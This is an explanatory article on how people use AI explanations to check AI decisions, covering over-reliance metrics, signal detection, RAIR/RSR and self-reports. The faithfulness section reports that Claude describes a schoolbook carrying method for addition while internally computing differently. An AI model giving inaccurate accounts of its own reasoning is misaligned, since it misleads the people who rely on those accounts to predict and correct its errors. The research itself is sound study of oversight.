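# How people use AI explanations to check AI decisions, and what makes checking costly

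## What does it mean to check an AI decision with an explanation?

Many AI systems propose an answer, such as a diagnosis, a loan decision or a verdict on a news claim, which a person then accepts or overrules. Developers often attach an explanation, meaning some display of why the system gave that answer. A person can use the explanation for verification, or checking, which means finding out whether a particular answer is correct before accepting it. Checking each answer takes time and mental effort. People can also use an explanation to cut down on reading, or simply as a reason to agree.

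Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, gave people short biographies from the internet and asked them whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. One biography describes a woman who has a degree in elementary education from Clemson University, began her teaching career at West End Elementary School and holds a national certificate in literacy. Before answering, participants saw the AI's guess, "professor", above the text. About half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against that guess.

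Most readers will see from the first sentence that the woman is a teacher, with or without highlights. Another biography in the same set is harder to classify. It describes a woman who completed surgical training at Yale, the National Cancer Institute and UCLA, and whom UCLA named its Outstanding Physician of the Year. The AI guessed physician, but the correct label was surgeon. Both answers fit the text fairly well, and knowing which words the AI relied on does little to help a reader choose between them.

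### The arrangement and the kinds of explanation

In most experiments on the subject, as in this one, a person receives a case to decide, an AI recommendation and perhaps an explanation, and then makes the final decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this AI-advised decision making and distinguishes it from other uses of explanations, such as debugging or auditing a model.

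Some studies show people the AI's answer straight away, while others first have them commit to their own answer and then let them revise it, so the experimenter can see who changed their mind. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that people who have just stated an opinion may be less inclined to follow the AI, and that asking for an answer first may not resemble ordinary use.

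The explanations differ too. Highlighted words are a feature-based explanation, which shows which inputs most influenced the AI's answer. For tables of data, this is usually a bar chart with one bar for each input. Chen and colleagues also tried example-based explanations, which showed the two most similar biographies from the AI's training data, with the AI's guess and the true profession for each.

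Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put several other kinds of explanation on one screen in *Show me the evidence*. Their participants judged an AI's verdicts on factual claims. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing the energy that went into building it, and the AI's verdict was "false". Some participants saw a rationale, a written argument for the AI's answer. For this verdict, the rationale was that the claim came from a distorted quotation and that, according to the original, a windmill on a good site could produce that much energy in three years or less. All participants could open source evidence, the documents they could use to check the verdict. The screen also showed a stated confidence of 31%, which the researchers derived from how evenly the model's probabilities were spread between "true" and "false". It does not mean that the verdict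 has a 31% chance of being right.

Highlights need a computation of their own, since a model does not come with a list of the words that mattered. A common method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain the guess "professor", the program makes thousands of copies of the biography, each with a random selection of words missing, and runs the model on every copy. It then looks for one number per word such that adding up the numbers for the words still present comes as close as possible to the model's output. Formally, it picks the weights $w$ that minimise

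$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the probability of "professor" that the model gives for copy $z$, $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros recording which words remain, and $\pi(z)$ gives more importance to copies that lie close to the original. The method also caps the number of words that may get a weight, so that a person can take in the result. In Chen and colleagues' study, words with positive weights appeared in red and words with negative weights in blue, with a darker shade for a larger weight.

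The result approximates how the model behaves near this one text, and it can mislead if a simple sum fits the model's behavior poorly even there. The weights describe only the model's output, so a word can have a large weight for "professor" whether or not the woman is a professor.

### Reliance, trust and working together

Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or following the AI's answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) sets out four possible outcomes, based on whether the AI is right or wrong and whether the person accepts or rejects its answer.

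| | Person accepts the AI's answer | Person rejects the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection (the person detects the error) |

A participant who accepts the AI's wrong answer of "professor" for the elementary school teacher has over-relied on the AI, while one who overrules a correct "professor" has under-relied on it. Measured as rates, over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of correct ones that they reject, though the exact formulas vary between studies.

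Studies also define over-reliance differently, which can affect their results. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI help, counts only cases where people had the right answer and gave it up for wrong advice. A broader definition also includes people who were already wrong and accepted a wrong AI answer. By the narrower definition, the teams were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, describe over-reliance as the most frequent kind of error. Both statements can be true because the definitions, tasks and people differ, but it would be a mistake to assume that accepting too much advice is always the larger problem.

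"Over-reliance" also need not mean that the person chose badly. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, deferring to that AI is sensible. On the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, the decision still counts as over-reliance in the table, because the categories depend on outcomes and not on what the person could have known.

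Trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always match reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to use it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that people also follow AI advice to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of the system. Warren and colleagues measured trust and reliance in 208 people and found a correlation of 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people used the AI's verdict. That figure needs some caution, because the same paper reports negative correlations within each of its three groups. The groups differed in neither trust nor reliance, which makes those results very hard to reconcile with a positive correlation overall, so the paper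 probably contains a sign error.

Complementary performance means that person and AI together do better than either does alone. This is a demanding standard. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve just by accepting everything, but then the pair does exactly as well as the AI and the person has added nothing. Fok and Weld give an example of a real gain. Take an image-labelling task with a thousand possible labels, an AI that is right only 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time. Suppose that the explanations let this person tell perfectly when the AI is right. The person accepts those answers and works alone on the rest, so the expected accuracy is

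$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$$

which is slightly better than the person's own 80%, with help from an AI that is nearly always wrong. A weaker partner who is right half of the time would reach 55% in the same way. Both people have near-perfect reliance by the standard of the table, yet one makes far better decisions. The table has a related blind spot in tasks with more than two options. A participant who rejects "professor" for the schoolteacher and picks "psychologist" has detected the AI's error and still got the answer wrong.

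### Faithfulness and verification

An explanation is faithful if it accurately shows how the AI reached its answer. It supports verification if it lets a reader tell whether the answer is right. Simple cases show that a faithful explanation does not always support verification.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, examined the inner workings of its language model Claude. Claude can add 36 and 59 and get 95. When a user asks how, it describes the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1. The researchers found that the model used a different process. One path of computation estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined into the answer.

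Claude's description is therefore unfaithful, but it is still a good way to check the answer. Adding 6 and 9 gives 15, so the last digit is 5 and 1 is carried. Adding 3, 5 and the carried 1 gives 9, which confirms 95 in a few seconds. The faithful account is a map of the model's internal activity, and at the time Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand such a map, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. A person who only wants to know whether 95 is correct would do better to add the numbers.

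Fok and Weld conclude that for an isolated decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation helps the person verify the answer. That seems right for such decisions. They grant that faithful explanations may help people learn what an AI can and cannot do, and here an unfaithful one could do harm. Someone who believed that Claude carried the 1 would expect the wrong kinds of mistakes from it. But most work on explanations, including LIME, has aimed at faithfulness, while people in the experiments have mostly had to decide whether to accept a single answer.

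### The hope and the results so far

The person's own knowledge was meant to connect the two jobs. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a doctor using a model that predicts a patient has flu. The display lists sneezing and headache as reasons for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as a reason against it. The doctor knows what flu looks like, so they can judge whether those reasons are good and reject the prediction if they are not.

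Ribeiro and colleagues also found that explanations can help people recognize a bad classifier. They deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies badly, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Then they showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world. After they saw explanations marking the parts of each image that had driven the prediction, only 3 did, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The effect is large, though some of it may be due to the same students looking at the pictures a second time.

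The students, however, were judging the classifier as a whole. Its reliance on snow is a good reason not to use it, but much weaker evidence that any one prediction is wrong, because most of its predictions were correct anyway. Fok and Weld call this being right for the wrong reason. A person who rejects such an answer makes a mistake, and a person who only becomes suspicious still has to work out the answer unaided.

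The opposite case, a credible explanation for a wrong answer, is probably more troublesome because nothing in it looks suspicious. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. If an AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise, a reader who looks only at the highlights has no reason to object.

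Results have been mixed and mostly disappointing. Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 21 of them, people with explanations failed to reach complementary performance. In three more they reached it, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. In the remaining five, the explanations seem to account for the complementary performance. Chen and colleagues cite several experiments in which feature-based explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers than the AI's prediction alone did. Raees and Papangelis, whose review also covers interventions other than explanations, counted seven studies with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative one and six with no explicit effect.

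In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by language models led people to follow the AI more often but did not meaningfully change accuracy. An exploratory analysis found that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. People were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) treats it as an open question whether explanations improve decisions beyond the effect of the prediction itself, or mainly affect how confident people feel. To measure the effect of each, the study reveals the prediction and the explanation in separate stages of the same decision.

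## How do studies measure reliance, over-reliance and error detection?

Suppose a person decides 100 cases with help from an AI, choosing between two options each time. The AI is right on 80 cases and wrong on 20. The person accepts 76 of the right answers and rejects 4, and accepts 12 of the wrong answers and rejects 8. Most measures of reliance start from four counts like these.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong | Total |
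|---|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts** | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| **Person rejects** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Agreement, the share of the AI's answers that the person accepts, is 88%. The person accepts 12 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, so over-reliance is 60%, and rejects 4 of its 80 correct answers, so under-reliance is 5%. The error detection rate is 40%, because the person rejects 8 of the 20 wrong answers. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the person makes 76 + 8 = 84 correct decisions, four more than the AI alone.

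Agreement with the AI is easy to compute but is a poor measure of decision quality. If an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right, someone who accepts all 80 right answers and 8 of the wrong ones agrees with it 88% of the time and makes 92 correct decisions. Someone who accepts 68 of the right answers and all 20 wrong ones has the same agreement rate but makes only 68 correct decisions.

Over-reliance is a more useful measure, but the raw percentage depends on the number of options. A person who ignores the AI and guesses will match a wrong AI answer 50% of the time with two options and 25% of the time with four. An over-reliance rate of 40% is therefore below chance with two options and well above it with four. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 14 used two-option tasks and 10 used tasks with more options (some used both), so comparing their percentages directly is risky.

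### Sensitivity and bias

A high error detection rate can come from careful checking or from rejecting a lot of answers. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, someone who rejects 40% of all answers at random will, on average, catch 8 of the errors and reject 32 of the 80 right answers.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the ability to tell right from wrong answers from the general tendency to accept. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice by calling it a hit when a person accepts a right answer and a false alarm when a person accepts a wrong one. The theory assumes that each answer leaves the person with some impression of how right it looks. Right answers look better on average, but the impressions vary, and those for right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves of the same width. The person accepts any answer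 whose impression lies above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and the bias $c$ describes where the cut-off lies:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

$H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. In the example, $H$ is 0.95 and $F$ is 0.60, so $d' = 1.645 - 0.253 = 1.39$ and $c = -0.95$. A $d'$ of zero means the person accepts right and wrong answers equally often, as someone guessing would, however many options there are. A negative $c$ means the person leans towards accepting.

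Now compare this person with two others who see the same 100 cases.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | $d'$ | $c$ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First person** | 76 | 8 | 1.39 | −0.95 | 84 |
| **Suspicious person** | 61 | 15 | 1.39 | −0.02 | 76 |
| **Careful checker** | 76 | 15 | 2.32 | −0.49 | 91 |

The suspicious person and the careful checker both detect 75% of the errors. But the suspicious person is no better than the first person at telling right answers from wrong ones. They are only more willing to reject answers, so they also reject 19 right ones, compared with four for the careful checker. An experimenter who reported only error detection would credit both with the same improvement.

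Whether extra suspicion is worth it depends on the costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes over-reliance as a cut-off that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. Under the assumptions above, and with an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, the best cut-off is

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{\text{cost of accepting a wrong answer}}{\text{cost of rejecting a right answer}}\right)$$

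If the two mistakes are equally harmful, this gives about −1.00 for the first person, who is already at −0.95. So although they accept 60% of the AI's errors, becoming more or less suspicious would hardly help. To improve, they would have to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the suspicious person does better, with a total harm of 5 × 5 + 19 = 44 units, compared with 12 × 5 + 4 = 64 for the first person.

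The formula for $d'$ gives no finite value when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which happens often because participants may see only a handful of wrong answers. The usual correction adds one half to each count and one to each total, which gives $H = (\text{hits} + 0.5)/(n + 1)$, where $n$ is the number of right answers. In the example, this only lowers $d'$ from 1.39 to 1.35. The correction matters much more for a participant who sees four wrong answers and rejects them all, because it changes the false-alarm rate from 0 to 0.10.

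Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks ranging from skin cancer to news headlines. When a person's own judgment differed from the AI's, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. A rough calculation from those averages gives a sensitivity ($d'$) of 0.43 and a bias ($c$) of +0.63, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. In the datasets that included explanations, the explanations had no consistent effect on sensitivity or bias.

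### Recording the person's own answer first

The figures from Berger and colleagues leave out every case where the AI merely agreed with the person. To do the same in the example, the experimenter has to know what the person would have answered alone. Suppose that the person gives a first answer, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision, with these results:

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Person ends with the AI's answer | Person ends with a different answer |
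|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The totals are the same as before, so over-reliance is still 60%. But of the 12 wrong answers the person accepted, they had already given 8 before seeing the AI's answers. They switched to the AI's wrong answer in only the other 4 cases.

This is why *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls for comparing joint decisions with decisions that people make without the AI's influence. Researchers who would rather not ask participants for a first answer can use a separate group that works without AI. The comparison can substantially lower estimates of over-reliance, because people and AI systems often make errors on the same cases. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where the AI was wrong and one person had disagreed with it. A second person who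 had not seen the AI's answer still gave the same wrong answer as the AI 53% of the time. Counting every match with a wrong AI answer as over-reliance would give a rate of 53% here, even though the second person had no AI advice.

When a study records people's first answers, researchers can also calculate a switching rate, the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Here it is 16 out of 28, or 57%. Some studies divide by all decisions instead, which gives 16%. Over-reliance figures for the same behaviour also vary with the calculation. Over-reliance is 60% as a share of all wrong AI answers, but 33% (4 out of 12) as a share of the wrong answers that contradicted a correct first answer. The formula printed in Raees and Papangelis's review divides those four cases by all 28 disagreements, which gives 14%.

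For numerical estimates, the usual measure is weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

The weight of advice measures how far people move their estimate towards the AI's. If someone values a flat at 200,000 euros, sees an AI estimate of 300,000 and settles on 240,000, the weight is 40,000 divided by 100,000, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Like the switching rate, it doesn't measure whether people should have moved.

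*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the AI's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is correct. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong.

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{first answer wrong, AI right, person switches to the AI's answer}}{\text{first answer wrong, AI right}} = \frac{12}{16} = 75\%$$

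$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{first answer right, AI wrong, person keeps their answer}}{\text{first answer right, AI wrong}} = \frac{8}{12} = 67\%$$

Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can observe whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The ideal score on both is 100%, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach it in practice, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could recognise.

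The researchers tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the AI. RAIR was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them (p = 0.05), while RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that the highlights did more than make people accept more advice, because that would also have lowered RSR significantly.

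That conclusion is probably too strong. Each average has a standard error of about three points, so a real drop in RSR of ten points would still be compatible with the data. Without highlights, people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time and to right advice 29.6% of the time, so they hardly told the two apart. Their high RSR of 71.9% mostly reflects a reluctance to change their minds rather than an ability to spot bad advice. Converted into $d'$, the group averages are roughly 0.04 without highlights and 0.23 with them. The highlights may have helped, but both figures are very low.

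It therefore makes sense to read RAIR and RSR together. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. A more lenient cut-off for accepting advice would produce this pattern, because people would accept more advice, both correct and incorrect.

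A combined score can improve even when people don't catch more of the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and there was no evidence that the effect of explanations depended on whether the advice was right. If an AI is right more often than not, accepting more of its answers tends to raise the combined score.

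### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) noticed a contradiction, which they describe in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Teams of a person and an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little. Yet when researchers count mistakes in the usual way, they find that most of the loss comes from over-reliance, meaning that people accept wrong answers. Guo and colleagues think the usual definition mixes up how often people follow the AI with how well they choose when to follow it.

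They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree:

$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final answer} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{AI's answer} \neq \text{first answer})$$

In the example this is the 57% switching rate. To judge whether 57% is too high, they calculate four scores. $B$ is the score that the person actually achieves. $R_0$ is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. $R$ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer that is more likely to be right. Finally, $R_m$ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but can choose the occasions. With $\Delta = R - R_0$ as the most that combining the two can add, there are two kinds of loss:

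$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{\Delta}$$

The person in the example gets 76 cases right alone and the AI gets 80, so $R_0$ is 80. If each case contains enough information to settle any disagreement, the ideal decision-maker gets 92 right: the 64 cases where both are right and the 28 where they disagree. Both are wrong in the other eight. The AI was right in 16 of the 28 disagreements, and the person followed it 16 times, so an ideal decision-maker with the same reliance level would also score 92. The reliance loss is therefore zero, and the discrimination loss is (92 − 84)/12, or 67%.

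So a person with 60% over-reliance by the usual measure follows the AI exactly as often as they should, but on the wrong occasions. Telling them to trust it less would be bad advice. Someone who always followed the AI would score 80, with a reliance loss of 100% and no discrimination loss. A warning might make sense for them.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered four-option questions from an American law school admission test. Bansal and others had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

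The reanalysis of another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, found that even an ideal decision-maker would barely have beaten the AI, because people had little information that the AI lacked. An explanation could therefore hardly have produced complementary performance. Fok and Weld include this experiment in their list of 21 failures, but at least this failure may reflect the choice of task more than the quality of the explanation.

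The main difficulty with the method is estimating the ideal score. When every case is a different text, researchers cannot observe how often the person and the AI are each right on cases of the same kind. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound, which treats the outcome of each case as knowable, and a lower bound, which groups similar cases together. Their conclusions held under both bounds. They also point out that an explanation that only reworks the case and the AI's answer would not change an ideal decision-maker's choice. Such an explanation can help real people only because they miss or misjudge some of the information they already have.

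### Should the outcome or the strategy count?

Under the usual definitions, whether reliance is appropriate depends on the result. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They contrast it with strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person follows whichever they could expect to do better, the AI or themselves, regardless of the result.

They object to grading reliance by outcome for two reasons. First, people couldn't know whether their reliance was appropriate until the result was in. It would be odd to say that a patient was wrong to see the best doctor in the world because the treatment happened to fail. Second, identical decisions can get different grades. If two loan applications have the same details and the AI gives the same advice on both, one borrower may default while the other repays. Following the advice would then count as appropriate in one case and not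 in the other.

A good outcome grade doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In Fok and Weld's image-labelling example, the two people both had near-perfect outcome-graded reliance but scored 82% and 55%. Fok and Weld prefer to grade reliance by strategy, or to drop the term "appropriate reliance" and measure overall performance.

Grading by strategy depends on what the person is supposed to know. They might know only their own and the AI's past records. They might also recognise unusual cases, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Or they might know that the AI rarely gives false positives, and so check only its negative answers. An explanation could add to this knowledge if it helps them verify the answer.

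In the running example, the AI is right on 80 cases and the person on 76. Someone who knows only that should accept every AI answer. They would get a perfect grade for strategy without catching any of the 20 errors, so a study of checking needs a measure that counts those missed errors. The objection about luck is also much weaker over many cases, because bad luck should affect people with and without explanations about equally. Grading by outcome requires only the correct answers, without the estimate of how likely each party was to be right that grading by strategy needs.

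Strategy seems the fairer basis for judging whether a single decision was reasonable, such as a doctor's choice to follow an AI. Outcomes over many cases are more useful for finding out whether an explanation helps people catch errors, provided that researchers report sensitivity along with the error detection rate. The framework of Guo and colleagues combines elements of both by comparing people's actual scores with those of an ideal strategy.

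### Doubt and trust are different measures

Some experiments offer a third choice, such as doing more research before deciding. Suppose the person in the example chooses this for 5 of the 8 wrong answers they did not accept. They have rejected only three answers as wrong, so their error detection rate is 15%, even though over-reliance is still 60%. Counting all eight as caught errors would overstate how many the person detected. People who ask for more research much more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right have some sense of which answers are doubtful, while those who ask equally often in both cases are just being cautious.

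Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate scepticism, verification and reliance because people can doubt an answer and use it anyway, look for an error and miss it, or reject an answer without having found anything wrong. Nearly all the studies in their review measured reliance. Of the 18 studies in their summary table, they list six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. In the rest, a change in how often people accept wrong answers doesn't show whether they checked more.

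Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which apparently draws on the same experiment as Warren and colleagues, people who said they relied more on the system also used its explanations somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26). But those who made more use of the source evidence reported relying on the system less. A design might therefore raise the questionnaire score without getting anyone to look at the evidence. Satisfaction can also mislead. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people enjoyed searching with a language model more than with a conventional search engine, even when their decisions were less accurate.

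### What researchers measure now

Raees and Papangelis searched for studies published from 2018 to 2025 that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. Of the 22 that qualified, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance. Ten used RAIR and nine used RSR, although both measures date only from 2023. Eight reported agreement and eight a switching rate. The review excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the field as a whole probably measures reliance less well than these counts suggest.

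Two-step designs, which make the newer measures possible, have become standard, and 20 of the 22 studies used one for at least part of their work. Twenty studies relied on novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Many of the tasks were also unrelated to what participants knew. A measured over-reliance rate may therefore reflect crowd workers' interest in the task, such as judging hotel reviews, as much as the effect of the explanation.

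All of these measures work best when an AI gives one answer that is either right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes why they work less well for language models. A model may give arguments for both options, or a user may accept its argument and still reject its recommendation. In a long conversation, the model's first suggestion can shape the user's later questions, so there may be no single moment when the user accepts or rejects the advice. And if someone asks for career advice, they may not find out for weeks whether it was good, or they may never find out.

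The paper suggests measuring how much of a model's text survives in the user's final version, and whether people achieve their goals. For factual questions, it proposes planting errors and tracking whether people open sources or ask follow-up questions. These actions are more direct evidence of checking, although opening a source does not show that someone read or understood it. Effort has to be measured separately, and some researchers estimate it by how much money people would give up to avoid a task.

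## What do people say they do with explanations, and does their behaviour match?

Researchers mostly learn what people use explanations for by asking them, either in a comment box at the end of an experiment or with a list of options after each decision. People report uses, such as searching a long document faster, that researchers could not find by counting how often people accept or reject the AI's answers. These reports are less reliable evidence of how often people do these things.

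### The uses people report

Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, collected unusually detailed comments from people with a background in law and administration. Participants read a non-disclosure agreement (a contract to keep information secret) and a statement about it, for example that the receiving party may keep some confidential information even after returning or destroying it. They had to decide whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. An AI proposed an answer. As an explanation, some participants then saw highlights on the words in the contract that most influenced the AI, while others saw the three training examples that had influenced it most, also with highlights.

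In the part of the study that asked for comments, 43 people judged 73 statements. The AI had got all of them wrong, according to the dataset's labels, and the researchers warned participants that it had probably made a mistake. Participants commented on 55 of the statements.

| What participants said about the explanation | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| It pointed to relevant text | 49.1% |
| It helped them confirm or adjust their own first view | 16.4% |
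| It pointed to irrelevant or misleading text | 10.1% |
| It did not help | 7.3% |

Participants most often used the explanations to find the right passage. One wrote that the highlights made it easier and quicker to go through the contract. Another complained that "looking at the highlighted sections wasted a lot of time", because so many had nothing to do with the statement.

Only a few comments describe checking the AI's answer against the explanation. One person rejected the AI's answer because the highlighted sentences did not support it. Others used the highlights to check their own answers. One participant, who had found no mention of technical information in the contract, looked through the highlighted parts, still found none, and felt more confident. This check is fairly weak, because a model that has misread a contract may also have failed to highlight the relevant passage.

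The people who made these comments expected the AI to be wrong, so they had little reason to use an explanation as grounds for agreeing with the AI. Comments might differ in a study where people expected it to be right.

Many people say they hardly use the AI at all. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 people to make predictions from short profiles. Half predicted whether a person had a high income, and half predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a short rule listing the facts that were enough to determine the AI's prediction, whatever else the profile contained. Afterwards, participants described their strategy in their own words, and two people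 sorted the descriptions into categories.

| Reported strategy | AI prediction only (100 people) | Prediction and explanation (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the data | 46 | 34 |
| The data and the AI | 14 | 25 |
| Mainly the AI | 7 | 9 |
| Gut feeling, alone or with the data | 8 | 7 |
| Blank or impossible to classify | 25 | 25 |

Of the 200 people who had AI help, 80 said they went mainly by the data and did not mention the AI, 39 combined the two, and only 16 mainly followed the AI. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's behaviour. Participants who could choose whether to reveal the AI's answer did so for just over half of the contracts, although they had to wait at least half a minute before the option appeared.

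People also differ in when they consult the AI. In the experiment by Bansal and others on law school questions and other tasks, some participants said they started from the AI's answer, while others said they decided for themselves first and then used it as a check. Chen and colleagues asked people to think aloud as they worked, and found that participants drew on three kinds of intuition: about the right answer, about which features of a case should matter, and about what an AI is likely to get wrong. Highlights mainly provide information relevant to the second kind.

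### Eight claims and the evidence behind them

Warren and colleagues recorded what people said they used and what they opened. Each of the 208 participants judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims. These included claims that a satanic-themed hotel was opening in Texas, that a scone can contain a third of a person's recommended daily calories, and that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. The AI was right on four claims and wrong on four, and in each group it stated confidence above 50% for two of the four.

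One group of 69 participants saw a rationale for each of the AI's verdicts. A second group of 70 saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which covered where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted and how this affected the AI's confidence. The remaining 69 saw an explanation that only restated the verdict and the confidence in a sentence. Everyone could click to open two short extracts from source documents. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and ticked every source of information they had based that decision on.

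| | All | Rationale | Uncertainty explanation | Restatement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sources people said they used (share of decisions)** | | | | |
| Source evidence | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| AI explanation | 51.8% | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |
| AI verdict | 41.1% | 45.8% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| AI confidence | 31.0% | 31.0% | 27.1% | 34.8% |
| Own knowledge | 20.3% | 15.8% | 19.6% | 25.5% |
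| **What people did** | | | | |
| Opened all the documents (share of people) | 64% | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Accepted right verdicts | 73.4% | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 35.7% | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

Source evidence came first overall, and all but three of the 208 people opened at least one document. In earlier experiments, few people clicked links to outside websites. Here the extracts were short and on the same screen, so looking at them took little effort. The questions may also have encouraged people to look, because after the first claim everyone knew that the researchers would ask whether they had used the evidence.

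The written explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. The share of people who opened everything fell from 83% to 55% and 57%, and Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation, alone or with one document, often gave people enough to decide. Consistent with this, participants described the explanations as useful summaries when they agreed with the documents. When the two disagreed, some participants used the mismatch to judge the AI. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

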